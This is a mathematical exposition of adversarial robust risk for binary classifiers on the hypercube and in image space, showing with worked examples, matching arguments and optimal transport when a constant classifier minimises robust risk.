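# Why the classifier with the lowest robust risk can be a constant function

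## What is robust risk, and what does a constant classifier score on it?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. In one case, a neural network that had correctly recognised a school bus labelled the picture an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice. Gourdeau's doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), traces the term to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that reported this case. Biggio and colleagues observed the effect independently that year, and spam-filtering researchers had been studying inputs built to fool classifiers since 2004. Security researchers use the term "evasion attack" for an attack that changes a model's input after training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes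 many defences against attacks on machine learning as "empirical and limited in nature", meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they do.

Robust risk measures how badly a classifier does under such attacks. It is roughly the probability that an adversary can change a random input into one on which the classifier errs. Once the input has changed, the right answer is no longer obvious, so researchers have defined an error in different ways.

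### The setting

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use a setting simple enough to compute everything by hand. The input space is the hypercube {0,1}^n, the set of all strings of n bits. A distribution D gives the probability of each string. The target c is the function that gives every string its true label, 0 or 1, and a classifier h is any function from strings to labels. (Learning theorists call h a hypothesis and c the target concept or ground truth.) The standard risk of h is the probability that it mislabels an unaltered input:

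Pr( h(x) ≠ c(x) ), with x random from D.

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The ball B_ρ(x) of radius ρ around x contains every string within Hamming distance ρ of x, including x itself. An adversary with radius ρ may replace x with any z in this ball. The definitions below depend only on whether a harmful z exists, not on whether a real attacker could find it in reasonable time, a distinction Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) make in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

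### What to compare the output with

After the change the classifier outputs h(z). Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they set this output against, and there are three candidates:

- The constant-in-the-ball risk uses the true label of the original input: Pr( there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x) ).
- The exact-in-the-ball risk uses the true label of the altered input: Pr( there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z) ).
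- The prediction-change risk uses the classifier's own output on the original input: Pr( there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ h(x) ).

At radius 0, the adversary cannot change the input, so the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risks both equal the standard risk, and the prediction-change risk is 0.

The risk is called "constant-in-the-ball" because a classifier h avoids the penalty at x only if it gives the same output everywhere in the ball around x. That output must also be correct at x, since x belongs to its own ball. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes this requirement as stability on top of correctness. The exact-in-the-ball risk does not require stability, so h may change its output inside the ball, provided that it does so exactly where c does.

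Different papers use different names for the same quantities.

| h(z) compared with | Gourdeau and colleagues | Diochnos and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c(x) | constant-in-the-ball risk (superscript C) | corrupted-instance risk (superscript CI) |
| c(z) | exact-in-the-ball risk (superscript E) | error-region risk (superscript ER) |
| h(x) | no name | prediction-change risk (superscript PC) |

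Diochnos and colleagues also write r for the radius and x' for the altered input. They use "robustness" to mean the average distance an adversary must move an input before the attack succeeds, so a high risk in their paper goes with a low robustness.

Other papers use these names less consistently. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) says that definitions "differ in subtle details" from one work to the next, which makes results hard to compare. An unqualified "adversarial risk" or "robust risk" probably means the constant-in-the-ball version, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) calls the more widely used of the two definitions that involve true labels. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses a direct counterpart for predicting real numbers, measuring an estimator by the largest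 squared gap, over the ball, between its value at the altered input and the true value at the original input.

The constant-in-the-ball risk is popular partly because checking its penalty at a data point requires only the classifier and the label that came with the point. Computing the exact-in-the-ball risk requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. The constant-in-the-ball definition also works when there is no target function and the data are just pairs (x, y) of inputs and observed labels, with y in place of c(x).

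### Three bits, worked by hand

In this example, the inputs are strings of three bits, all eight equally likely. The target is x1 AND x2, which outputs 1 when the first two bits are both 1 and does not depend on the third. The adversary may change one bit. The table gives the constant-in-the-ball penalties for two classifiers, the target itself and the constant function that outputs 0.

| Input x | True label | Strings one bit away with the other label | Target penalised? | Constant 0 penalised? |
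| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | none | no | no |
| 001 | 0 | none | no | no |
| 010 | 0 | 110 | yes | no |
| 011 | 0 | 111 | yes | no |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | yes | no |
| 101 | 0 | 111 | yes | no |
| 110 | 1 | 010, 100 | yes | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 011, 101 | yes | yes |

In the row for 010, the true label is 0. The adversary changes the first bit, which gives 110. The target outputs 1, the true label of 110, but the constant-in-the-ball risk compares this output with the label of 010 and counts an error. This happens at six of the eight strings, so the target's constant-in-the-ball risk is 3/4. The constant 0 errs only at the two strings whose label is 1, so its risk is 1/4.

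General formulas give the same risk for the target as the count does. The function x1 AND x2 is a monotone conjunction, meaning that it outputs 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2019 paper, gives the target's risk at radius 1 as (k+1)/2^k for a conjunction of k bits under the uniform distribution. Of the 2^k settings of the chosen bits, one has no zeros and k have exactly one zero. A single change flips the label only from these k+1 settings. For k = 2, the risk is 3/4. Diochnos and colleagues reach the same value with a formula that covers every radius. Their comparison does not include the constant 0 because they consider only conjunctions of at least one variable.

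On the exact-in-the-ball risk the order reverses. The target agrees with itself on every string, so its risk is 0 whatever the adversary does. The constant 0 now fails wherever the adversary can reach a string whose label is 1, and that is possible from six of the eight. Here are all the scores, with the constant 1 added:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Prediction change |
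| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Constant 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Constant 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |

Neither of the two risks that involve true labels is always larger than the other. The constant-in-the-ball risk is the larger of the two for the target function and the smaller for the constant function 0.

### Why a constant's score never moves

The two constants have the same constant-in-the-ball risk as standard risk, and this is no accident of the example. Let h output b on every string. Then h(z) = b for every z in every ball, so the condition "there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)" says only that c(x) ≠ b. The radius has dropped out. Whatever the radius,

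constant-in-the-ball risk of the constant b = Pr( c(x) ≠ b ),

which is the probability of the other label. With two labels, the better of the two constants therefore never scores worse than 1/2. In the three-bit example, an adversary who may change two bits can flip the target's output from every string, which raises the target's risk to 1. The constant 0 still scores 1/4.

A constant function has a prediction-change risk of 0 on any data, because its output never changes. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets this reading of robustness aside because a classifier that always predicts one class is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one over the number of classes. The constant-in-the-ball risk takes the true label into account, so a constant function's risk includes every input it mislabels. Even so, in the example,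 the function that labels every string correctly has three times the constant-in-the-ball risk of a constant function.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the altered string represents. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the term "corrupted instance" fits a task in which the classifier must recover the original's true label from a damaged copy. The answer 1 is wrong if 110 is a damaged copy of 010, and the target should be penalized for it, but the answer is correct if 110 is a new input. The two readings differ only because a small change can alter the true label. Diochnos and colleagues use "truth proximity" for the contrary assumption that every string the adversary can reach from x has the same true label as x. Where that holds, c(x) and c(z) are equal throughout the ball and the two risks are the same. They consider the assumption reasonable for photographs that look the same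 to a person, but it fails at six of the eight strings in the three-bit example.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this puzzle tend to mix claims of quite different strength. Here, R(h) denotes the constant-in-the-ball risk of h for a fixed target, distribution and radius.

- The target has positive robust risk: R(c) > 0.
- A constant beats the target: R(b) < R(c) for b = 0 or b = 1.
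- A constant beats every function, in the sense that no function scores lower: R(b) ≤ R(h) for all h.

Only the last of these is collapse, meaning that a constant classifier minimises the risk. If a constant has lower risk than the target, the target's risk must be positive, but the other inferences from one item to the item above it can fail.

The target has positive robust risk if even one input of positive probability has an oppositely labelled string within the radius. Suppose the target is the majority vote of nine bits, under the uniform distribution, and the adversary may change one bit. One change can flip the majority only on strings with four or five ones, which are 252 of the 512. The target's robust risk is therefore about 0.49, which is large but still lower than the exactly 0.5 that each constant scores.

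A constant can also beat the target while some third function beats both. This happens with three bits when only 000 and 111 occur, each with probability 1/2, and the target is the first bit. Flipping that bit changes the target's label for either string, so the target's risk at radius 1 is 1, while each constant scores 1/2. The majority vote of the three bits scores 0, because no single change to 000 or 111 alters the majority. A learner who minimised the constant-in-the-ball risk here would get a classifier that labels both possible inputs correctly.

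In the journal version, Gourdeau and colleagues write that for some targets the constant function minimises the robust risk at radius 1, and they head the relevant appendix "Robust Risk Minimizer". But the proposition in that appendix shows only that the constant 0 has a lower robust risk than the target when the target is a monotone conjunction. Gourdeau's thesis keeps both the claim and the proof. The claim may well be true, but proving it requires an argument that covers every function on the hypercube.

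In the three-bit example with target x1 AND x2, the constant 0 is penalized only on the two strings labelled 1, which are 110 and 111. To do better, a function would have to avoid the penalty on at least one of them. If it avoids the penalty at 110, it outputs 1 on the whole ball around 110. That ball includes 010 and 100, whose true label is 0, so the function is penalized on both. In the same way, a function that avoids the penalty at 111 is penalized on 011 and 101. Every function is therefore penalized on at least two of the eight strings, so the lowest possible risk is 1/4, which the constant 0 attains.

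## Why does a larger radius favour a constant function, and when is a constant exactly optimal?

The proof for the three-bit example worked because each string labelled 1 had strings labelled 0 so close that no function could be robustly correct on both. If we track which strings conflict in this way, the same argument gives an exact test for collapse with two labels.

### Two parts of the risk

A classifier h can incur the constant-in-the-ball penalty at x in two ways. It may mislabel x itself, or it may label x correctly and give a different output somewhere else in the ball. No input falls under both headings, so the probabilities add:

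R_ρ(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ c(x) ) + Pr( h(x) = c(x), and h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in B_ρ(x) ).

The first probability is the standard risk, which does not depend on ρ. The second, the instability term, cannot decrease as ρ grows, because a larger ball contains every string in the smaller one. For a constant function, the instability term is 0 at every radius. In the three-bit example, the constant 0's robust risk came entirely from the standard risk, while the target's came entirely from the instability term.

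The majority vote of nine bits under the uniform distribution shows how fast the instability term can grow. A string with w ones is w − 4 bit flips from the nearest string with the other label if w is at least 5, and 5 − w flips otherwise.

| Radius | Strings from which the adversary can flip the majority | Target's risk | Risk of either constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.5 |
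| 1 | those with 4 or 5 ones | 252/512 ≈ 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | those with 3 to 6 ones | 420/512 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | those with 2 to 7 ones | 492/512 ≈ 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 4 | those with 1 to 8 ones | 510/512 ≈ 0.996 | 0.5 |
| 5 | all | 1 | 0.5 |

The constants overtake the target at radius 2.

Let A be the set of inputs on which h outputs 1, and expand A by adding every point within the radius of it. Robust risk counts as errors the inputs labelled 0 that lie in the expansion of A and the inputs labelled 1 that lie in the expansion of A's complement. For the constant 0, A is empty, so its expansion is empty too. Any non-constant function has two non-empty regions, and both expand.

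A non-constant function cannot avoid instability altogether. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, call a classifier certifiably robust at x with radius ε if it gives the same output on the whole ε-ball around x. They point out that no non-trivial classifier on R^d, the space of lists of d real numbers, has this property at every point for a fixed radius, because it fails within ε of the decision boundary. A similar argument works on the hypercube. If two strings have different outputs and one is turned into the other a bit at a time, the output must change at some step, and the strings before and after that step are one bit apart.

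This result shows that fragile points exist, but they add to the robust risk only if they have positive probability. For example, when only 000 and 111 occurred, the majority vote of three bits had fragile points at all six other strings but a robust risk of 0.

Awasthi and colleagues also explain why the best classifier is harder to find for the robust risk than for the standard risk. Choosing the more probable label for each input separately minimises the standard risk. This fails for the robust risk because the output at z affects the penalty at every x within the radius of z. In R^d, even proving that a minimiser exists is nontrivial, and they do so for the common norms. On the hypercube, a minimiser always exists because there are only finitely many functions.

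### Conflicting pairs

We call h robustly right at x if it outputs c(x) on the whole ball around x. The robust risk is the probability of drawing an input where h is not robustly right.

Suppose that x has label 0, x' has label 1, and some z lies within the radius of both. Being robustly correct at x requires h(z) = 0, and being robustly correct at x' requires h(z) = 1, so no classifier h can be robustly correct at both. Such inputs form a conflicting pair. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls them "adversarially indistinguishable".

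On the hypercube, two oppositely labelled strings conflict exactly when their Hamming distance is at most 2ρ. If they differ in k bits, flipping ⌈k/2⌉ of those bits in one string and the rest in the other makes the strings identical. Any way of making them identical requires at least ⌈k/2⌉ flips in one of the strings. An adversary who can change only one bit therefore creates conflicts between strings two bits apart, even though they can't turn either string into the other.

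Only conflicting pairs prevent a classifier from being robustly right on every input. If a set of inputs contains no conflicting pair, the balls around members with different labels do not meet, so a classifier h that outputs 1 on the balls around the members labelled 1 and 0 everywhere else is robustly right on the whole set. The lowest robust risk is therefore the smallest total probability of inputs whose removal leaves no conflicting pair.

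### Thresholds at n/2 and n

Two strings of n bits differ in at most n places, so when ρ ≥ n/2, every string labelled 0 conflicts with every string labelled 1. No function can then be robustly right at two strings with different labels, so every function's robust risk is at least the smaller of Pr(c(x) = 0) and Pr(c(x) = 1). The better constant has exactly this risk, so it is optimal for every target and every distribution.

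No smaller radius gives such a guarantee. Suppose 2ρ < n, only the all-zeros and all-ones strings occur, each with probability 1/2, and the target is the first bit. The balls of radius ρ around these strings do not overlap, so some function has a robust risk of 0, while each constant has a robust risk of 1/2.

At ρ = n, the ball around every string is the whole hypercube. A non-constant function takes both values in that ball, so it is penalised at every input and its risk is exactly 1. Gourdeau includes this extreme case in a table comparing the two definitions of robust risk, where a constant minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk and the target function minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

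If the radius ρ is n − 1 instead of n, a non-constant function can have a robust risk below 1. Let h output 1 on a single string a and 0 elsewhere. The complement of a differs from a in all n bits, so the adversary cannot reach a from it. If the complement has label 0 and positive probability, h classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, so h has a robust risk below 1.

When the radius is at least n/2, no function has lower robust risk than the better constant function, although a non-constant function may tie with it. When the radius reaches n, every non-constant function has the worst possible risk, while the better constant's risk is still at most 1/2.

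### The grey-image threshold

An image with d pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a point in the cube [0,1]^d. Under the maximum norm (written ℓ∞), an adversary with radius ε can change every value by up to ε. Two differently labelled images conflict exactly when they differ by at most 2ε in every value, because the image halfway between them is then within reach of both.

No value can differ by more than 1 between two images, so at ε = 1/2 all differently labelled images conflict. The uniform grey image, with every value at 1/2, is within reach of all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that no classifier can do better than random guessing at an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.5, because the adversary can turn any image into solid grey, and it uses this limit as a sanity check for claims about defences. Bhagoji and colleagues reach the same limit for two equally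 common classes, a maximum accuracy of 0.5. If one of the two classes is more common, the limit is above 0.5, because a constant that always names the more common class is right as often as that class occurs.

At ε = 1 the ball around any image is the whole cube, so every non-constant function has a robust risk of 1. The thresholds 1/2 and 1 correspond to n/2 and n on the hypercube.

Both thresholds are radii at which collapse no longer depends on the data. For real pictures, the trouble starts at smaller radii. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that noise of size 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, completely unrecognisable. People can often still read the handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard collection, at 0.3.

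The radius at which a constant is certain to be optimal depends on the norm. In Euclidean distance (ℓ2), opposite corners of [0,1]^d are √d apart and each is √d/2 from the grey centre, so a constant is certain to be optimal from ε = √d/2, which is 14 for a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image. But the same guide puts the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label below 9, so at least half of the digits belong to a conflicting pair by ε = 4.5.

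### An exact test by matching

Below the guaranteed thresholds, whether a constant is optimal depends on the target and the distribution. An exact test exists for two labels and finitely many inputs.

Pair up probability across conflicts. For each conflicting pair (x, x'), choose an amount m(x, x') ≥ 0, so that the amounts involving any one input never add up to more than that input's probability. Let M be the total over all pairs. A function fails to be robustly right at one member of each pair at least, so each pair contributes at least m(x, x') to its risk, and the limit on the amounts prevents double counting. Therefore every function satisfies

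R_ρ(h) ≥ M.

This holds for any way of choosing the amounts, and the largest possible M gives the best bound. That bound is exact. In a graph whose edges only join one group of vertices to another, the König–Egerváry theorem states that the largest matching has the same size as the smallest set of vertices touching every edge. Here the vertices are inputs, the groups are the two labels and the edges are conflicts. A set that touches every edge is a set of inputs that one can give up to remove all conflicts. The weighted version of the theorem, which follows from linear-programming duality, gives

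lowest robust risk = largest probability that one can match across conflicting pairs.

Suppose 1 is the rarer label. The constant 0 has risk Pr(c(x) = 1), and no matching can exceed this because each pair uses up some probability labelled 1. So the constant 0 is optimal exactly when some matching covers the whole rarer class.

Hall's theorem restates this as a condition one can check set by set. For any set A of inputs labelled 1, let N(A) be the inputs labelled 0 that conflict with at least one member of A. A complete matching exists exactly when

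Pr(N(A)) ≥ Pr(A) for every such A.

If the condition fails for some A, there is a better function than the constant 0. It is robustly correct on A and on every input labelled 0 outside N(A). Such a function exists because no two of these inputs conflict. Compared with the constant 0, it gains Pr(A) in robust accuracy and loses only Pr(N(A)), which is smaller.

The three-bit example passes the test. At radius 1, the target x1 AND x2 gives label 1 to 110 and 111. Pairing 110 with 010 and 111 with 011 covers the whole rarer class. The inputs in each pair differ in one bit, and the test allows two. A constant is therefore optimal here, although the general threshold does not yet apply because 2ρ is 2 and n is 3.

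### Four strings

A slightly larger example shows how both the radius and the probabilities enter. Suppose that only four strings of six bits occur:

- P = 000000 and Q = 111000, with label 0;
- S = 111100 and T = 111111, with label 1.

The distances between differently labelled strings are 4 for P and S, 6 for P and T, 1 for Q and S, and 3 for Q and T. At radius 1, only Q and S conflict. At radius 2, all of these pairs conflict except P and T.

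| Radius | Probabilities of P, Q, S, T | Largest matching | Lowest risk | Better constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Q–S 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | P–S 0.25, Q–T 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | P–S 0.1, Q–T 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | P–S 0.2, Q–T 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The middle two rows have the same strings, labels and radius, and the classes are balanced in both. In the row where the lowest risk is 0.2, most of the probability is on P and T, which do not conflict. Hall's condition fails there for the set containing only T, because T has probability 0.4 and the only string it conflicts with, Q, has probability 0.1. The function that outputs 1 when more than three bits are 1 is robustly correct at P and T and has a risk of 0.2.

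When all four strings are equally likely and the radius is 2, that same function is still robustly right only at P and T, so its robust risk is 0.5. The two constants have the same robust risk, and 0.5 is the lowest possible. But the function labels all four unaltered strings correctly, so its standard risk is 0, compared with 0.5 for the constants.

So exact collapse, where a constant is among the minimisers, does not always force a learner to choose a constant. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) makes the same point for real-valued inputs, with examples of robust-risk minimisers that differ in standard risk. The tie here also breaks if some probability moves from the outer strings to the inner ones. With probability 0.2 each on P and T and 0.3 each on Q and S, a complete matching still exists (P–S 0.2, Q–T 0.2, Q–S 0.1), so the constants' robust risk stays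 at 0.5, but the accurate function's rises to 0.6.

### The same test as optimal transport

For continuous data one cannot list the pairs, and the usual tool is optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Bhagoji and colleagues take the distribution of inputs with one label and the distribution of inputs with the other, each scaled to total 1. A transport plan, or coupling, pairs all of the first with all of the second. Pairing two conflicting inputs costs 0 and pairing any other two costs 1. Let C be the lowest average cost of any plan. For two equally common classes, their theorem says

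lowest robust risk = (1 − C)/2.

The pairs that a plan makes at cost 0 form a matching across conflicts. The best plan pairs a share 1 − C of the probability at cost 0, and each class makes up half of the data, so the lowest robust risk is (1 − C)/2. In the first row of the table, Q goes to S at cost 0 and P goes to T at cost 1. Each move carries half of each class, so C = 1/2 and the lowest risk is 1/4. In the second row, both moves have cost 0, so C = 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2. If C = 1, no positive amount of probability can be paired at cost 0, and some function achieves a robust risk of 0.

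The theorem allows any measurable classifier and needs only mild conditions on the space and on what the adversary can reach. Bhagoji and colleagues remark that for finite spaces it is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. If the learner is restricted to a class of functions, such as neural networks of a given architecture, the formula still gives a lower bound on the risk. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves a similar characterisation more simply. It uses Kantorovich duality, the transport counterpart of the duality between matchings and the inputs a classifier must give up. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends this characterisation to classes of unequal size, where some of the more common class's probability is left over after all of the rarer class's has been matched.

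The transport version also shows what the adversary does at collapse. To construct a plan, Bhagoji and colleagues let the adversary move the inputs of both classes within the allowed radius, then compare the two distributions of altered inputs. C is the smallest total variation distance the adversary can leave between them, where total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. When C is 0, the altered inputs have the same distribution whatever the original label was, so a classifier gains nothing by using them to predict the label.

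In the second row of the four-string table, the adversary can do this with two meeting points. It changes P and S to 110000, which is two bits from each, and Q and T to 111110, which is two bits from Q and one from T. Each altered string is then equally likely to have come from either label. If one class is more common, the adversary hides every input from the rarer class among altered inputs from the more common one, so the best prediction everywhere is the more common class.

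### More than two labels

With three or more labels, knowing which pairs of differently labelled inputs conflict is not always enough to find the best possible accuracy under attack. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) record sets of any size in which the inputs have different labels and the adversary can move them all to a common point. They also let the classifier randomise its answer, and the adversary must choose the altered input before seeing the random draw. Suppose q_x is the lowest probability of the correct answer that the adversary can force at x. The q's of any recorded set sum to at most 1, because the probabilities of the different labels at the common point sum to at most 1. Maximising the average q under these limits is a linear program, and its maximum value is the best possible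 accuracy under attack.

Their smallest example has three inputs u, v and w with three different labels. If the adversary can reach one point from all three, the best accuracy is the probability of the commonest input, and a constant is optimal. Suppose instead that each two of the inputs share a reachable point but all three do not. At a point shared by u and v, a classifier can rule out w and toss a coin between the other two labels. It is then right with probability 1/2 whichever input occurs. The constant remains optimal only if one of the inputs has probability at least 1/2. (The paper prints these values as losses, but they are the accuracies that its linear program returns.)

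The n/2 threshold on the hypercube guarantees that a constant is optimal only among deterministic classifiers, because a randomised one can have a lower robust risk. Suppose the four two-bit strings are equally likely, each has its own label, and the adversary can change one bit. Then 2ρ = n, and any two strings conflict. A deterministic function is robustly right on at most one string, so the constants, with a risk of 3/4, are the best deterministic functions. Each string can be reached from only three originals, itself and its two neighbours. A classifier that picks uniformly at random among those three labels is right with probability 1/3 at every altered input, so its risk is 2/3. At ρ = 2 the adversary can reach any string from any other, and randomising no longer lowers the risk.

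With only two labels, randomising never reduces the lowest achievable robust risk, because the q's of a conflicting pair sum to at most 1 and so the matching bound still holds. The grey-image threshold also holds for randomised classifiers, with any number of labels, because the adversary can turn every image into the same grey one.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) restates an earlier formulation that gives a condition covering all these cases. The best robust accuracy equals the smallest total mass that can lie above every class at every point after the adversary has moved the classes. This mass is at least the probability of the most common class. The two are equal, and a constant is optimal even among randomised classifiers, exactly when the adversary can move the classes so that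 each of the others lies entirely beneath the most common one. The other classes may overlap there, since the mass only has to lie above each class separately.

The 2025 paper extends this duality to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most training procedures use and which scores a classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If every input can reach a common point, the best classifier under cross-entropy is still constant, but it outputs the frequency of each class rather than a single label.

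### What a bounded space contributes

The guaranteed thresholds exist because the hypercube and the cube [0,1]^d are bounded. Their size limits how far apart two classes can lie, and once 2ρ exceeds that limit, any two points from different classes conflict. An unbounded space such as R^d has no such limit, so no radius makes a constant optimal for every distribution on it. For any ε, two classes can lie more than 2ε apart, and some non-constant function then has a robust risk of 0.

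For a particular distribution on an unbounded space, a constant may still become optimal at a finite radius. This happens at a large enough radius for any two classes that occupy a bounded region. It also happens for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, once the adversary can shift both means to the same point. For other distributions, no constant is optimal at any finite radius. For example, let x be a real number with density e^(−|x|)/2 and let the target output 1 for positive x. The function that outputs 1 whenever x > −ε is robustly correct at every positive input and at every input below −2ε. Its robust risk is (1 − e^(−2ε))/2, which approaches 1/2 as ε grows without reaching it. Each constant has a robust risk of 1/2, so this function has a lower risk than either constant at every finite radius.

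### When a risk of zero is out of reach

Papers on robustness often ask when some function can have a robust risk of 0. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* observes that this requires the two classes to lie at least 2ε apart. On the hypercube, a single conflicting pair whose members both have positive probability rules it out. A constant is optimal only under a much stronger condition, which is that the matching covers the whole rarer class. If the matching covers some but not all of that class, the best function is not a constant, although its robust risk is still above 0.

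Gourdeau illustrates the zero-risk condition by surrounding every input that can occur with its ball. If the region covered by the balls is connected, only a constant target allows a robust risk of 0. A function with zero robust risk is constant on each ball, and neighbouring balls share points, so the function must give one output throughout the region. It is also correct on every input that occurs, so the target must have the same label on all of those inputs.

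When the data are connected, only a constant function can have zero instability on them. That does not make a constant optimal, because it still incurs standard risk. Under the uniform distribution on the hypercube, every string occurs and the region is connected from radius 1, so no function has zero robust risk when the target is non-constant. But the majority vote of nine bits has lower robust risk than the constants at radius 1, so they are not optimal there.

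The constant functions are not optimal at radius 2 either, although they do much better than the target. Strings with different labels conflict only if they are at most four bits apart. The all-zeros string is five bits from the nearest string with the other label, so no matching can cover it. The function that outputs 1 when at least three bits are 1 is robustly correct at the all-zeros string and at every string with five or more ones. Its robust risk is 255/512, just below that of the constants.

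At radius 3, conflicts reach to distance 6 and a complete matching exists. Count strings by their number of ones, and match them as follows, spreading each amount evenly over the pairs in which the second string contains all the ones of the first:

| Ones in the string labelled 0 | Ones in the string labelled 1 | Strings' worth of probability matched | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
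| 1 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 27 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 83 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 |

The amounts add up to 256, the number of strings with each label. For the majority of nine bits, a robust risk of 0 is therefore impossible from radius 1, the constants have a lower robust risk than the target from radius 2, and a constant is optimal from radius 3. The general threshold guarantees that a constant is optimal only from radius 5.

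## How can a constant win when only one bit may be changed?

At a radius of n/2 or more, a constant is optimal whatever the data. But if the target is a parity function or a monotone conjunction and the distribution is uniform, a constant is optimal from radius 1, however long the strings are.

### Parity

A parity function computes whether a chosen set of bits, called its index set, contains an odd number of ones. Parity functions are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a learner who may ask for the labels of strings it chooses can identify a parity function exactly with n questions.

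Flipping any bit in the index set changes the count of ones by one, which changes the label, so an adversary can change the target's output on every string with one flip. If the index set is not empty, the target's constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 1 under any distribution, at every radius of at least 1. Under the uniform distribution, half of the strings have each label, so each constant has a risk of 1/2.

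A pairing argument shows that no function has robust risk below 1/2, so none beats the constants. If we choose one bit i of the index set and pair every string x with the string x' that differs from it only in bit i, the pairs cover the whole hypercube without overlapping. The two strings in a pair have different labels and are one flip apart, so they conflict, and any function h fails on at least one of them. They are also equally likely, so the robust risk of h is at least 1/2. A larger radius can only add failures, so the constants stay optimal at every radius of 1 or more.

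In the four-string example, an accurate function tied with the constants in one case, but with parity no other function ties with them. Suppose h has a risk of exactly 1/2 at radius 1. Then h is robustly right at exactly one member of every pair, whichever relevant bit is used to form the pairs. If we start at a string where h is robustly right and flip relevant bits one at a time, h alternates between failing and being robustly right. So for any fixed setting of the irrelevant bits, h is robustly right at all the strings with one label and at none with the other, which forces it to output a single value on all of them. If that value differed between two settings of the irrelevant bits, it would differ between some two settings one bit apart. Every string with either of those settings would then have a neighbour with the opposite output, so h would be robustly right at none of them, which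 contradicts the pairing. Therefore h is constant.

A learner that minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk on this problem must therefore return a constant function, which mislabels half of all unaltered strings, even though another function labels them all correctly.

### Conjunctions

Now suppose the target is a conjunction of k bits, again under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau proves that the constant 0 has a lower risk than the target at radius 1. The target's risk is (k+1)/2^k, because strings where all k bits are 1 contribute 2^(−k) and strings with exactly one zero among those bits contribute k·2^(−k). The constant 0 fails only at the strings labelled 1, so its risk is 2^(−k).

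For a larger radius, count the zeros. A string with j zeros among the k bits is j flips away from label 1 when j is at least 1, and a string with no zeros is one flip away from label 0. For every ρ ≥ 1 this gives the formula

R_ρ(c) = 2^(−k) · [ C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,ρ) ],

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of k. Diochnos and colleagues have the same formula. With k = 10 the values are as follows.

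| Radius | Target's risk | Constant 0's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% |

Gourdeau's proposition compares the constant with the target only. To compare it with every function, pair each string labelled 1 with the string that differs from it in the first of the k bits. That partner has label 0, lies one flip away and is equally likely, and no two pairs share a string. As with parity, every function fails on at least one member of each pair, so every function has a risk of at least 2^(−k). The constant 0 attains this. (In the terms of the matching test, the pairs are a matching that covers the whole rarer class.)

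For k ≥ 2, the constant 0 is also the only minimiser. If another function is robustly right at a string labelled 1, it outputs 1 on the whole ball around that string, so it fails at the k strings labelled 0 in that ball. Each of those k strings is in the ball of only one string labelled 1, because the only way to reach a string labelled 1 with one flip is to change its one relevant 0 back to 1. The function therefore fails at at least k strings labelled 0 for every string labelled 1 at which it is robustly right. A function that is robustly right at no string labelled 1 can match the constant 0 only by being robustly right at every string labelled 0. The balls around those strings cover the hypercube, so that function outputs 0 everywhere.

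### One decisive bit is enough

The pairings for parity and conjunctions each need only one bit whose flip changes the label of every string in the rarer class. Whenever such a bit exists and the distribution is uniform, the constant function that outputs the more common label is optimal at every radius of 1 or more, by the same argument.

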